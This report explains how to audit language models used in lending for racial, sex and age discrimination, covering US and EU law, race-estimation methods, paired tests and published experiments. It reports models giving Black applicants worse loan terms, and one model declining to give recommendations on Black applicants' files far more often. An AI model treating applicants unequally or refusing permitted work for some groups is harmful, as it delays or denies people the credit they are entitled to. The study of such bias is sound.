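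### Mortgages and the Fair Housing Act

For mortgages, disparate impact still matters, because the Supreme Court based its 2015 decision on the Fair Housing Act itself, and a regulator cannot repeal a statute. In January 2026, however, HUD (2026), the federal housing department, proposed to withdraw its regulations on disparate impact under that Act. The proposal would delete the section that contains the legal test, along with one related sentence, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Remove Its Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Rule* (2026). It was still pending in late April, when Lehman (2026) explained in *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* that courts would have to decide such claims without agency regulations if HUD went ahead.

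The test in HUD's rules resembles the one that the Bureau removed from Regulation B. The person suing must show that a practice has a discriminatory effect. The lender must then show that the practice serves a substantial and legitimate interest, and it can still lose if a less discriminatory alternative would serve that interest. The Supreme Court added that the person suing must identify the policy that causes a statistical gap, not just show that the gap exists. If an audit finds a gap of 15 percentage points in mortgage approvals, the lender therefore also needs to know whether the gap arises when the model extracts the applicant's income, when it suggests a decision, or when the underwriter reviews the file.

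Both statutes cover race, colour, religion, national origin and sex, but only the Fair Housing Act covers disability and families with children, and only ECOA covers age, marital status and income from public assistance. If a mortgage model treated Robinson worse because she is 41, her federal claim would be for disparate treatment under ECOA. If a neutral rule excluded more people of her age, neither statute would clearly help her while the amended Regulation B stands.

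### State law and the Earnest settlement

States can enforce their own discrimination and consumer protection laws whatever the Bureau does. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance on civil rights protections in lending and other fields. They affirmed that federal and state protections remain enforceable and that they will continue to enforce them (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

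In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a company that makes and refinances student loans. Her office alleged that Earnest had failed to test its automated underwriting for disparate impact. One input to the model was the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, which the office said put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage in approvals and loan terms. The office also alleged that Earnest had trained models on arbitrary human decisions and had automatically rejected some applicants because of their immigration status. The settlement required Earnest to adopt written policies for its models and to test the models for unfair outcomes.

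Although Earnest's system was not a language model, a language model that reads a whole application could learn a similar association from the name of a college, even if nobody chose the college as an input. The settlement is a limited precedent because no court ruled on the allegations. It also predates the change to Regulation B, so it does not establish how much a state could achieve under its own law alone. It does show that a state can pursue a lender for failing to look for a disparity, as well as for causing one.

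Colorado went further in 2024 with a law on AI in important decisions, including lending. It required developers and users of such systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The legislature then postponed the law's start from February to 30 June 2026, and its terms remained contested. A lender with customers in Colorado should confirm which text and start date apply before designing tests around them.

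### Credit models under the EU AI Act

Annex III of the EU AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if its intended purpose is to evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, with an exception for fraud detection. The category covers natural persons, so a model that assesses only companies falls outside it. The rules for high-risk systems of this kind were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments in 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027.

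A model that suggests whether to approve a person's loan clearly belongs in this category. Summarising is harder to classify. The Act exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless they profile people, which includes using personal data to evaluate someone's economic situation. Software that copies figures from pay stubs into a table could plausibly be exempt, but a model that reads the same pay stubs and describes Robinson's income as "unstable" probably could not.

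Under the EU AI Act, developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. Before using a credit-scoring system, a lender must also assess its effects on people's fundamental rights. The Act does not set a maximum gap in approval rates, so an auditor has to choose and justify a measure. Other EU and national laws determine whether a particular disparity is unlawful.

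### A worked audit scope

Suppose Robinson's lender operates only in Massachusetts and receives 5,000 mortgage applications and 3,000 personal loan applications each year. Its language model reads each file, writes a half-page summary and suggests "approve", "refer for closer review" or "deny". A human underwriter sees the summary and the suggestion before deciding. The lender rents the model from a vendor, so the scope excludes an internal audit.

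The auditor should record whether the model suggests approving, referring or denying each applicant. Suppose the model suggests approving 70 of 100 white applicants and 70 of 100 Black applicants with similar finances. Of the remaining 30 in each group, it suggests referring 20 white applicants and denying 10, but referring 10 Black applicants and denying 20. Counting only approvals would show no disparity, even though the model suggests denying twice as many Black applicants as white applicants.

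The audit needs a record of the underwriter's decision separate from the model's suggestion. Suppose the model suggests denial for 50 of 200 Black applicants and 50 of 200 white applicants, and underwriters approve everyone else. If they overturn 5 of the suggested denials for Black applicants and 15 for white applicants, the final denial rates are 22.5% and 17.5%. The model suggested denial at the same rate for both groups, so the gap of 5 percentage points arose in the human review. Without both records, the lender might try to fix the wrong part of the process.

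| Output | Question | Test | Main legal reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | Does the wording or choice of facts change with the applicant's apparent group? | Paired test | Disparate treatment, both products |
| Summary | Does the model omit income or helpful explanations more often for some groups? | Comparison of real summaries with the original documents | Disparate impact: Fair Housing Act for mortgages, state law for both products |
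| Suggestion | Does it change when only the signal of the applicant's group changes? | Paired test | Disparate treatment, both products |
| Underwriter's decision | Do differences between the model's summaries change what underwriters decide? | Underwriters receive different summaries of the same file at random | Disparate treatment, both products |
| Final decision and interest rate | Do applicants with similar finances fare differently, and at which step does the gap arise? | Outcome audit | Disparate treatment for both products; disparate impact as above |

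For both products, the auditor compares Black, Hispanic, Asian and American Indian applicants with non-Hispanic white applicants, women with men, and applicants aged 62 or over with younger ones. For mortgages, the paired tests also cover whether an applicant has a disability or children, for instance by changing a line about disability income or parental leave while keeping the amount of income the same. The auditor fixes the comparison groups before seeing the results, because some group will come out ahead by chance, and choosing that group afterwards as the point of comparison would exaggerate the gaps.

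Robinson is both Black and a woman, and a model could penalise that combination without penalising white women or Black men, so the paired tests should vary race and sex together as well as separately. Approval rates from real decisions are less reliable for small groups. If only 50 of the year's mortgage applicants are American Indian, a single decision changes that group's approval rate by 2 percentage points. A paired test avoids this problem because the auditor can create as many applications as needed.

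The lender also has to decide in advance what it will do about each result. If changing the applicant's name consistently changes the model's suggestion, the lender should correct the model, because a name has no legitimate bearing on repayment. The lender should first investigate the cause of any gap in real mortgage approvals. If the lender later has the model draft denial letters, it should add another row to the scope, because ECOA entitles rejected applicants to specific reasons.

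Lenders need to settle some legal points before the audit begins. Regulation B gives certain voluntary self-tests some confidentiality if the lender corrects the problems it finds, but it does not protect an ordinary review of existing loan files. A paired test is more likely to qualify than an outcome audit because it creates new information. Lenders also asked the CFPB to confirm that they may still estimate applicants' race or sex to check their own compliance. The agency declined to add this to the rule, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation.

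## Finding out which group applicants belong to

An outcome audit compares decisions across groups, so the auditor must know which group each applicant belongs to. Keisha Robinson's lender has this information for most of its 5,000 yearly mortgage applications but not for its 3,000 personal loan applications. Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex. The ban keeps this information from both the people who make the decisions and anyone who wants to check those decisions.

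Home loans are the main exception. Regulation B itself requires lenders to collect some of this information for certain loans secured by a home, and HMDA requires mortgage lenders to collect and report similar details (CFPB, 2017). *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) describes HMDA as a source of data that regulators and plaintiffs can use to find discriminatory patterns, though HMDA doesn't itself forbid discrimination. Applicants may decline to answer, so even mortgage records have gaps. Age is easier to determine because lenders normally have every applicant's date of birth.

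### Estimating race from a surname and an address

For other loans, US regulators and lenders commonly estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The CFPB used it in a 2013 case against the auto lender Ally, and the case ended in payments of $98 million.

The method starts from a Census Bureau table that gives the racial make-up of people with each common surname. Suppose that 50% of people named Robinson are Black, 45% are white and 5% belong to other groups. The auditor then finds what share of each group's national population lives in the applicant's area. Suppose this share is four times as large for Black people as for white people or others, a ratio of 4:1:1. The auditor multiplies the two figures for each group, then divides each product by their total, 2.50, so that the resulting probabilities add up to 1.

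| Group | Surname | Area | Product | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.50 | 4 | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| White | 0.45 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| Other | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

An auditor could easily multiply by the area's own racial make-up by mistake, instead of by this 4:1 ratio. That would count the country's white majority twice, because the surname table already reflects it. The United States has about five white residents for every Black one, so an area with this ratio has roughly four Black residents for every five white ones. Multiplying by those numbers would put the probability that Robinson is Black below one half.

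BISG assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where someone lives. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, note that this fails when relatives with the same surname live near each other. An extended version of BISG also uses first names. If "Keisha" were ten times as common among Black people as in the other two groups, Robinson's probability of being Black would rise from 0.80 to about 0.98. For surnames missing from the census table, *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) replaces the usual generic guess with a model's prediction based on the name itself.

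The estimates are often wrong about individuals, especially Black Americans. Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2023), in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors?*, point out that Black and white Americans share many surnames, largely as a legacy of slavery. Xin and colleagues applied the extended method to 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. Of the voters it labelled Black, 73.9% were Black, which they report as its accuracy for Black voters. But the method correctly labelled only 65% of the 433,825 Black voters, and it labelled 140,072 of them, or 32%, as white.

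### Keeping the probabilities or picking the likeliest group

An auditor can count Robinson as one Black applicant, since that is her most likely group, or as 0.80 of a Black applicant, 0.18 of a white applicant and 0.02 of an applicant from another group. Keeping the probabilities seems safer because it discards no information, but either approach can overstate or understate a disparity.

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with two neighbourhoods. The richer one has 70 white and 30 Black applicants, and the poorer one has 30 white and 70 Black applicants. The lender approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one, so the true approval rates are 70% for white applicants and 30% for Black applicants, a gap of 40 percentage points. An auditor who knows only the addresses and assigns each applicant to the most likely group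 will label everyone in the richer neighbourhood white and everyone in the poorer one Black, and find a gap of 100 points. Weighting each applicant by the probability of belonging to each group gives the correct gap of 40 points.

The errors change if the same applicants go to lenders with different policies:

| Richer area: white / Black approvals | Poorer area: white / Black approvals | True gap (points) | Likeliest group | Weighted |
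|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 100% | 0% / 0% | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| 80% / 60% | 80% / 60% | 20 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 70% / 80% | 20% / 30% | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |

Assigning each applicant to the most likely group tends to overstate the gap when approval depends heavily on where people live, because the auditor labels successful Black applicants in the richer area as white. Weighting understates the gap when a lender treats Black applicants worse than their white neighbours. It splits every applicant at an address in the same way, so it counts some of the white neighbours' approvals as Black applicants' approvals. If the lender favours Black applicants over their neighbours, as in the last row, weighting overstates the gap. This could affect audits of the newer language models that slightly favour Black applicants.

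Chen and colleagues tested both approaches on about 17 million HMDA applications, using only location to estimate race. Picking a group overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them. Auditors who pick a group often leave out applicants whose most likely group has a probability below a cutoff. Raising the cutoff from 50% to 90% increased the share left out from 6.5% to 63% and made the overstatement worse.

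Greenwald and colleagues found that BISG understated the gap in small-business loan approval rates between non-Black and Black applicants. The gap was 1.3 percentage points with BISG but 2.3 points when they classified race from LinkedIn photographs. They suggest that lenders may favour applicants whom regulators' BISG estimates will count as Black. However, misclassification alone would also shrink the measured gap, so the difference isn't strong evidence that lenders did this.

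Xin and colleagues show two opposing errors in one dataset, which combines the North Carolina voters with local car insurance prices. By self-reported race, Black voters faced monthly premiums $2.66 higher than white voters. Mixing up the groups would by itself have reduced the measured difference to $1.71, but the estimated labels gave $3.42 because both the labelling errors and the prices varied by neighbourhood. Location probably matters more here than in most lending, since the premiums varied only by ZIP code, age and sex.

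### Correcting the estimate

Better methods work backwards from the mixture. In the table's second row, the richer area is 70% white and has an overall approval rate of 74%, while the poorer area is 30% white and has a rate of 66%. If w and b are the white and Black approval rates,

0.7w + 0.3b = 74 and 0.3w + 0.7b = 66

The only solution is w = 80 and b = 60, which recovers the true gap. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (Fisher, Lesnik and Schäfer, 2025) does this for many applicants at once by regressing approval on the race probabilities.

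The correction assumes that surname and address have no connection with approval once race is known. The table's first row violates this assumption, so the equations give approval rates of 175% for white applicants and −75% for Black applicants. Fisher and colleagues therefore also propose a version that uses only surnames. In a partly synthetic test on 2023 mortgage data from Los Angeles, they combined this version with race shares that varied by income. The typical error in the Black-white adverse impact ratio (one group's approval rate divided by the other's) fell from 10.6 points to 2.2. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2025) developed a related method that cut errors by up to 84% in a test on voter records.

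Even the surname-only version may fail for language models, because the applicant's name may be in the model's input. If a model penalises names that sound Black, Black applicants with distinctive surnames will fare worse than other Black applicants, and the correction will overstate the gap.

Robinson's lender can test any of these methods on its own mortgage applicants, because it has names, addresses and reported race for most of them. It can estimate their race, calculate the approval gap from the estimates and compare it with the gap based on reported race. The CFPB also used mortgage applicants to assess BISG, in *Using Publicly Available Information to Proxy for Unidentified Race and Ethnicity* (2014). A method that fails on the lender's mortgages is unlikely to be reliable for its personal loans. Success on mortgages is weaker evidence, because people who apply for personal loans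 may have different incomes and live in different places.

### Asking applicants or using a third party

Regulation B has a narrow exception that lets a lender ask applicants about their race or sex for a self-test. According to Chen and colleagues, answering must be voluntary, the answers must not affect the decision, and the lender may use them only to check compliance. The lender should keep the answers out of any file that the model or an underwriter can read. Every person Black and colleagues interviewed from a lender covered by fair lending law described a dedicated fair lending unit, which would be a natural place to store the answers.

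Self-reports are more accurate than estimates for the people who answer, but those people may not represent all applicants. Suppose 400 Black applicants seek personal loans and the lender approves 240 of them, or 60%. If 180 of the approved applicants and 60 of the rejected ones report their race, the approval rate among respondents is 75%. If the white approval rate is also 75%, the audit misses the 15-point gap. Asking before the decision helps, though applicants who expect a refusal may still be less willing to answer.

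Late answers cause a similar problem. *Bias Delayed is Bias Denied?* (2025) studied US health records in which patients' race was recorded later than other information. An early assessment of high blood pressure in Arkansas would have found almost no difference between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, although fuller records showed a difference. Estimating missing race data from names and addresses did not reliably solve the problem.

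A lender can use a trusted third party to compare approval rates without seeing applicants' group data. The lender sends its decisions and the details needed for matching. The third party links these to race data it holds separately and returns only the approval rates for each group. Xin and colleagues consider this potentially more reliable than estimating race, but it depends on how many applicants the third party can match. The third party also has to suppress results for very small groups. If it reported that a branch had one American Indian applicant and rejected that person, the lender might easily work out who it was. Paying another company to ask applicants their race also might not exempt the lender from Regulation B's ban on asking.

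### European rules on sensitive data

EU data protection law treats racial or ethnic origin as a special category of personal data, which organisations may process only on limited grounds. Sex and age are not special categories, so a European lender can usually compare men with women, or older applicants with younger ones, under the ordinary rules.

The AI Act originally let developers of high-risk systems use special-category data to detect and correct bias. Amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026 extended this legal basis, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*. According to the law firm DLA Piper, developers of high-risk systems may still use such data only where strictly necessary. They must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not suffice, and meet several other safeguards. An auditor who could answer the question with invented applications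 would therefore struggle to justify collecting real applicants' ethnicity.

Permission to use the data doesn't make it available, and BISG is hard to use in Europe. Many countries publish no table of surnames by ethnic group, and estimating someone's ethnicity from a name probably itself counts as processing sensitive data.

### Small and overlapping groups

Suppose 13% of the applicants for personal loans are Black, half of those applicants are women, and 15% of those women are 62 or older. The lender then receives about 29 applications a year from older Black women. If it approves 65% of them, the margin of error on that rate is about 17 percentage points.

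The audit would need about 180 older Black women to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap at the usual 5% significance level, if their rate were 65% and a much larger comparison group's were 75%. Reaching that number would take more than six years, by which time the lender would probably have replaced its model. Detecting a 5-point gap would take about 670 women. These figures assume that the lender knows each applicant's race and sex. If errors in estimating them halved the measured gap, the required sample would roughly quadruple. A year's data with no significant gap for this group should therefore count as inconclusive rather than a pass.

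Errors in estimating race can also differ by sex. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (Dasanaike, 2026) used voter records from six US states to show how married surnames cause mistakes. The version of BISG that also uses first names correctly classified 55% of Asian women but 65% of Asian men. The gap was smaller among Hispanic voters, and the method did slightly better for Black women than for Black men. In North Carolina, it correctly classified only 11% of Hispanic women who had changed their surname and shared it with a partner of another race. Using their earlier surnames raised this to 51%.

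The mistakes distort approval rates if the misclassified women differ financially from others in their group. Dasanaike gives a formula for the error in a weighted estimate:

error = δ × m(1 − m)(p − q) / (mq + (1 − m)p)

Here m is the share of women in the group who have the surname of a husband of another race, q is the average probability the method gives that these women belong to their own group, and p is the same average for the group's other women. The difference δ is the other women's average outcome minus that of the women with such surnames. Suppose m is 20%, q is 0.2 and p is 0.8, and the lender approves 80% of the women with such surnames and 70% of the others. The true approval rate is 72%, but the weighted estimate is 70.6%, which would exaggerate a disparity against the group's women. An auditor can look for former surnames in credit reports and check how much using them changes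 the result.

A paired test avoids all these difficulties because the auditor sets the group signal, such as a name or a stated age, and doesn't need anyone's personal data. The main requirement is that the model associates the signal with the intended group.

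## Paired tests: changing only the applicant's group

Suppose a lender uses a paired test to find out whether its model responds to racially distinctive names. The auditor makes two copies of each of 1,000 past mortgage applications, one with a typically white name and one with a typically Black name, and compares the model's recommendations. Everything else stays the same, so if the model consistently denies the copies with typically Black names more often, the names are the cause.

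### Building the pairs

Real applications make a better starting point than invented ones, which can combine incomes, debts and house prices in ways the lender never sees. The sample should include both denied and approved applications. It also needs many different files, because sending the same few repeatedly does not make them more representative. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests to five models, but their lending requests came from only 12 basic credit files. They acknowledge that this limits how far their results apply to other applicants.

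The auditor then chooses how to signal the group. Stating the applicant's race is clear but unrealistic. Names are more realistic, but they can suggest more than race. In *Validated names for experimental studies on race and ethnicity*, Crabtree, Kim and colleagues (2023) surveyed about 4,000 people in the United States on their impressions of 600 names. Respondents thought that people with Black or Hispanic names had less education and lower incomes than people with white names. If a model makes the same assumptions, a gap between names may partly reflect presumed income. This matters to a researcher explaining the gap, but it is a poor excuse for a lender, whose files already state the applicant's income.

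The auditor can reduce this problem by choosing Black and white names that people associate with similar incomes. The auditor can also ask the model in a separate session which group it associates with each name, since the survey measured only human perceptions. The test needs many names, assigned at random. If every version B belonged to "Keisha Robinson", even 1,000 pairs would measure only the model's response to that name.

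A neighbourhood is a natural way to signal an applicant's group in a mortgage application, but it is hard to change a neighbourhood's racial make-up and nothing else. Agarwal and colleagues took 8,373 applications for homes in Black, Hispanic or Asian neighbourhoods and matched each with a mostly white neighbourhood in the same metropolitan area. They then replaced the original neighbourhood's minority share and its income relative to the area with the matched neighbourhood's figures. For Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York, Llama-3.1-8B denied 54.7% of the original applications and 34.0% of those changed to a mostly white neighbourhood. Mistral-7B showed almost no difference.

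The neighbourhoods were matched on income to within 10%, so income probably explains little of the 20-point gap. An auditor could check this by changing only the minority share. The denial rates are a poor guide to what ordinary applicants would face, because real lenders had turned down every application in the sample.

Holding everything else fixed takes care when the model reads a whole loan file. Robinson's name appears on her pay stubs, bank statements and letter, and perhaps in her email address. If the auditor changes it only on the application form, the model may treat the mismatch as a sign of fraud. The auditor should use a simple script to replace the name throughout the file, because a language model asked to rewrite the documents might change other wording too.

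The pairs should also cover a range of creditworthiness. A model will approve a very strong applicant under almost any name, so a sample full of strong applicants could hide a gap that affects people near the borderline. To avoid this, auditors can submit each pair several times with different credit scores. They can then also compare the effect of changing the name with the effect of changing the score.

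### Running the test

The auditor should use the exact model version, prompt and settings that the lender uses, and start a new session for each request so that the model cannot see its earlier answers. The auditor should also send the two versions close together and in random order. If all the white names went first, the vendor might update the model before the Black names were sent.

Auditors often set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model selects its next token, to zero. This reduces variation between runs but doesn't eliminate it. Microsoft warns developers that even fixing the seed, the starting point for the random selection, doesn't guarantee identical answers. It advises them to monitor the "system fingerprint" returned with each answer, which can reveal changes in the underlying system.

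Some newer models don't let auditors change the temperature. An error message posted in *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, shows a model rejecting any temperature other than the default. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, Claude Sonnet 5 ignores the setting without returning an error, so an auditor could believe the temperature was zero when it wasn't.

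How much the answers vary depends on the task. *LLM Output Drift* (2025) reports 480 runs of financial tasks on five models. Database queries stayed stable, but answers based on retrieved documents drifted by 25% to 75%. Reading a loan file is probably closer to answering from retrieved documents.

To measure this variation, the auditor can submit some applications twice without changes. If the model's decision differs for 6% of them, chance alone may also produce different decisions between versions A and B for about 6% of applications. Random variation affects both versions equally, so it shouldn't create a gap in approval rates on average, but it can hide a small one. Running each version five times and comparing the shares of approvals reduces this problem. The five runs still count as one application in the analysis, because counting them as five would overstate the evidence.

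An audit should include refusals to answer in its results, because an auditor who keeps only the pairs with two answers will miss any difference in how often the model refuses for each group. Bowen and colleagues found that Claude 3 Opus, a 2024 model, answered almost every request about a white applicant but only 74% of those about a Black applicant, even after up to ten attempts. It often replied, "I do not feel comfortable providing a recommendation". A lender using such a model might have to send Black applicants' files for manual review, which would delay their loans.

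### Analysing 1,000 pairs

Suppose the model can suggest only approval or denial, and the 1,000 pairs produce these results:

| | Version B (Black name): approve | Version B: deny | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version A (white name): approve | 700 | 60 | 760 |
| Version A: deny | 35 | 205 | 240 |
| Total | 735 | 265 | 1,000 |

The model approved 76.0% of the applications with white names and 73.5% of the same applications with Black names, a gap of 2.5 percentage points. To judge whether chance could explain the gap, the auditor can use McNemar's test. It ignores the 905 pairs in which the model gave the same answer twice, since they don't favour either group. If names made no difference, the other 95 pairs should split about evenly, like 95 tosses of a fair coin. The test measures how far the actual split of 60 to 35 departs from that:

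χ² = (60 − 35)² / (60 + 35) = 625 / 95 = 6.58

This value gives a p-value of about 0.01, meaning a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time if names had no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from 0.6 to 4.4 points. The auditor has good evidence that the gap exists, but only a rough idea of its size.

Analysing the two versions as if they came from 2,000 unrelated applicants would be a mistake, because the p-value would be about 0.20 and the auditor would probably dismiss the gap as chance. Most of the variation in approvals comes from differences between loan files, and comparing the two versions of each file removes that variation. If the two decisions differ in 9.5% of pairs, as here, the auditor needs about 1,200 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a 2.5-point gap. With unrelated applicants, the auditor would need about 4,700 in each group.

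McNemar's test has several versions, and the choice between them matters most when few pairs disagree. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) compared five of them across 9,595 scenarios with up to 100 pairs. The traditional "exact" test was so conservative that it often missed real differences. In one medical example with only eight disagreeing pairs, it gave a p-value of 0.070, while the formula above gave 0.034. Fagerland and colleagues recommend a compromise called the mid-p test, which detected differences nearly as well as the formula above and never exceeded the 5% false-alarm rate in their scenarios. For the 1,000 pairs here, all three versions give p-values between 0.010 and 0.014.

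A small gap can be statistically significant. Names may also have affected decisions even when the split is balanced. If the 95 pairs had split 48 to 47, the approval rates would be almost equal, but the model would still have changed its answer for 95 applicants. The repeated submissions of unchanged files show whether random variation can account for that many changes.

### Why the ratio of approval rates misses the gap

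Many fairness reports use the adverse impact ratio, which is 73.5 / 76.0, or 0.97, in this example. A common rule of thumb from US employment law treats a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as a warning sign, and *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) applies this threshold to automated decisions. The lender's model passes easily. With 76% of white-named versions approved, the ratio would fall below 0.80 only if the gap exceeded 15 points.

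The four-fifths rule is a crude screen for comparing real groups of people, who may differ in many relevant ways. In a paired test, the applicants differ only in their group, so even a small consistent gap needs an explanation. The ratio of approval rates is particularly uninformative when a lender approves nearly everyone. If a model approves 96% of white applicants and 87% of otherwise identical Black applicants, the ratio is 0.91, which passes the four-fifths rule, although the Black applicants are about three times as likely to be denied.

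Evidence from hiring also supports testing for gaps in both directions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested each of 14 models on 24,024 pairs of job applications and found that racial bias reversed direction between older and newer models.

Testing many groups also makes false positives more likely. Among 20 comparisons with no real differences, one will on average appear significant at the 5% level. Agarwal and colleagues tested 15 combinations of state and racial group for each model and prompt, so they adjusted their p-values to limit the share of false discoveries.

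### The 2024 mortgage experiment

Bowen and colleagues ran the first widely known paired test of language models in lending, and later studies have borrowed much of its design. They drew 1,000 applications for conventional 30-year mortgages from the 2022 HMDA data. Lenders had approved 92% of them. The public data omit credit scores, so the researchers assigned each application scores of 640, 715 and 790 in turn. They submitted each combination once with a Black applicant and once with a white applicant, making 6,000 requests to GPT-4 Turbo.

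The prompt listed the loan amount, property value, income, standard ratios, state, credit score and race. It asked the model whether to approve the loan and which interest rate to offer, from 3% to 10% in half-point steps. To analyse the answers, the researchers used a regression:

y = β₁ × CreditScore + β₂ × Black + φ + u

Here y is either the model's approval decision (1 if approved, 0 if not) or the interest rate it chose. Black is 1 if the prompt described a Black applicant and 0 if it described a white one, and u is the variation that the equation doesn't explain. φ is a loan fixed effect, a separate constant for each of the 1,000 original applications. It absorbs everything that stays the same across the six versions of an application, such as income and property value, so the regression compares only versions of the same application. Because each loan appears equally often with each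 race at each score, β₂ is the average difference in y between the Black and white versions.

The model approved Black applicants 8.5 percentage points less often than otherwise identical white applicants and offered them interest rates 35 basis points higher. The model could choose rates only in half-point steps, so the rate gap is equivalent to moving about 70% of Black applicants up one step.

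The gaps were wider for riskier applicants. The researchers estimated that a Black applicant with a credit score of 654 was 13.3 points less likely to be approved and paid an interest rate 47 basis points higher. On an average loan of $334,000, the higher rate would add about $35,700 in interest over 30 years. The approval gap also grew, to about 15 points, for applicants whose debt-to-income ratio was one standard deviation above average.

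Dividing the effect of race by the effect of credit score expresses it more intuitively, in credit-score points. To match the effect of being Black, a white applicant's score would have to fall by about 120 points for approvals, but only about 30 points for interest rates. The approval figure is so high partly because a 61-point fall in credit score, one standard deviation in the experiment, reduced GPT-4 Turbo's approvals by only 4.3 percentage points. An auditor who reports the effect of race in credit-score points should therefore also report the gap in approvals or interest rates.

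Three months later the researchers repeated the test, and the gaps had grown to 13.5 percentage points and 44 basis points. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.3 hardly changed the results, so random selection probably doesn't explain the increase. A change in the vendor's system is more plausible, though the experiment can't confirm it.

### Names, cities and other traits

When Bowen and colleagues replaced the stated race with names, the gaps shrank to 1.3 percentage points in approvals and 10 basis points in interest rates. They used names that more than 80% of respondents in the survey by Crabtree and colleagues had perceived as Black or as white. Both gaps were statistically significant. The approval gap was 15% as large as the one for stated race, and the interest rate gap was 29% as large.

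In the city test, the prompt placed each application in the city with either the largest or the smallest Black share in its state, among cities of more than 50,000 people. Applicants in the cities with larger Black shares received interest rates 6 basis points higher, while approvals didn't differ significantly. The strength of the racial signal varied widely by state. The two cities were 92.3% and 10.3% Black in Georgia but 1.2% and 0.6% Black in Montana, so the Montana pairs hardly tested race. Cities also differ in wealth and house prices, which might affect a model's decisions even when the prompt states the applicant's own finances.

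The researchers also submitted applications with no race stated, which shows whether a gap comes from a penalty for one group or an advantage for the other. Describing the applicant as Black lowered approvals by 7.7 percentage points from this baseline, and describing the applicant as white raised them by 0.8, so most of the gap was a penalty for Black applicants. Hispanic applicants had a smaller penalty of 1.2 points and were charged interest rates 12 basis points higher. Asian applicants did about as well as white applicants.

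In a separate test of age, the model approved 70-year-olds 1.6 percentage points less often than 30-year-olds and charged them interest rates 17 basis points higher. For 50-year-olds, the difference in rates was 4 basis points. The researchers found no significant difference between men and women in approvals or interest rates.

### Eight models from 2023 and 2024

The same test on eight models showed that the interest-rate gap was not peculiar to GPT-4 Turbo:

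| Model | Share of all applications approved | Black approval rate minus white (points) | Black interest rate minus white (basis points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) | 58% | −31.9 | 47.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (2024) | 86% | −8.3 | 36.5 |
| GPT-4 | 87% | +0.3 (not significant) | 9.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91% | −8.5 | 35.2 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 97% | −1.1 | 19.3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80% | −9.8 | 23.8 |
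| Llama 3 8B | 100% | None | 6.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | −0.3 (not significant) | 23.7 |

All eight models gave Black applicants higher interest rates, but the approval results varied widely. Llama 3 8B had no approval gap only because it approved everyone, and its interest rates still differed by group. An audit should therefore include an outcome with more than two possible values, such as an interest rate or a risk score. Across the models, the credit-score equivalent averaged about 52 points for approvals and 22 for interest rates.

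More capable models were not reliably fairer. Claude 3 Opus had a much larger approval gap than the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet, and GPT-4 Turbo had larger gaps than the older GPT-4. Bowen and colleagues concluded that the pattern might persist in future models, but later models often show no gap in such tests. Vohra and Ravikiran found none in the five models they tested in 2026.

### Comparing the model with real lenders

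Bowen and colleagues also tested whether the model judges risk well, which a gap between identical applications doesn't show. They used 1,000 of the approved loans that they had matched to Freddie Mac records, which include true credit scores. With no race in the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's suggested interest rates rose and fell with the risk premiums that real lenders had charged. The suggested rates also predicted missed payments better than those premiums did. Once the researchers took credit scores into account, however, the model's rates added no significant information, so its skill seems to have come mainly from reading the credit score correctly.

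Adjusting for credit score, debt and loan-to-value ratio cut the model's racial gap in interest rates from 30 basis points to a statistically insignificant 5.5. When the prompt stated each borrower's actual race, the same adjustment cut the gap only from 68 basis points to 43. Real lenders' adjusted gap was about 3 basis points, which was also statistically insignificant.

Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2025), in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, similarly found that applicants' risk explained most of the racial gap in real lenders' denials. The remaining gap was 1 to 2 percentage points, much smaller than the 8.5-point gap GPT-4 Turbo produced when the prompt included race.

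Bowen and colleagues argue that the model's extra charge was unlikely to maximise profit because Black and white borrowers had similar repayment records, but this evidence is weak. About 10% of all borrowers fell behind. The estimated difference between the groups was 1 percentage point, with a margin of error of about 8 points, so Black borrowers in the sample could have been considerably riskier or safer than white ones. Charging people more because of their race is still disparate treatment, even if race helps to predict repayment.

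### The objection that lenders don't state an applicant's race

The largest gaps in the experiment look artificial because a lender would not normally state in a model's input that an applicant is Black. Bowen and colleagues accept that automated underwriting systems may not receive this information, but they argue that a stated race should be the easiest signal for a model to recognise and ignore, so a model that fails to ignore it may also respond to subtler signals. Their tests with names and cities support this.

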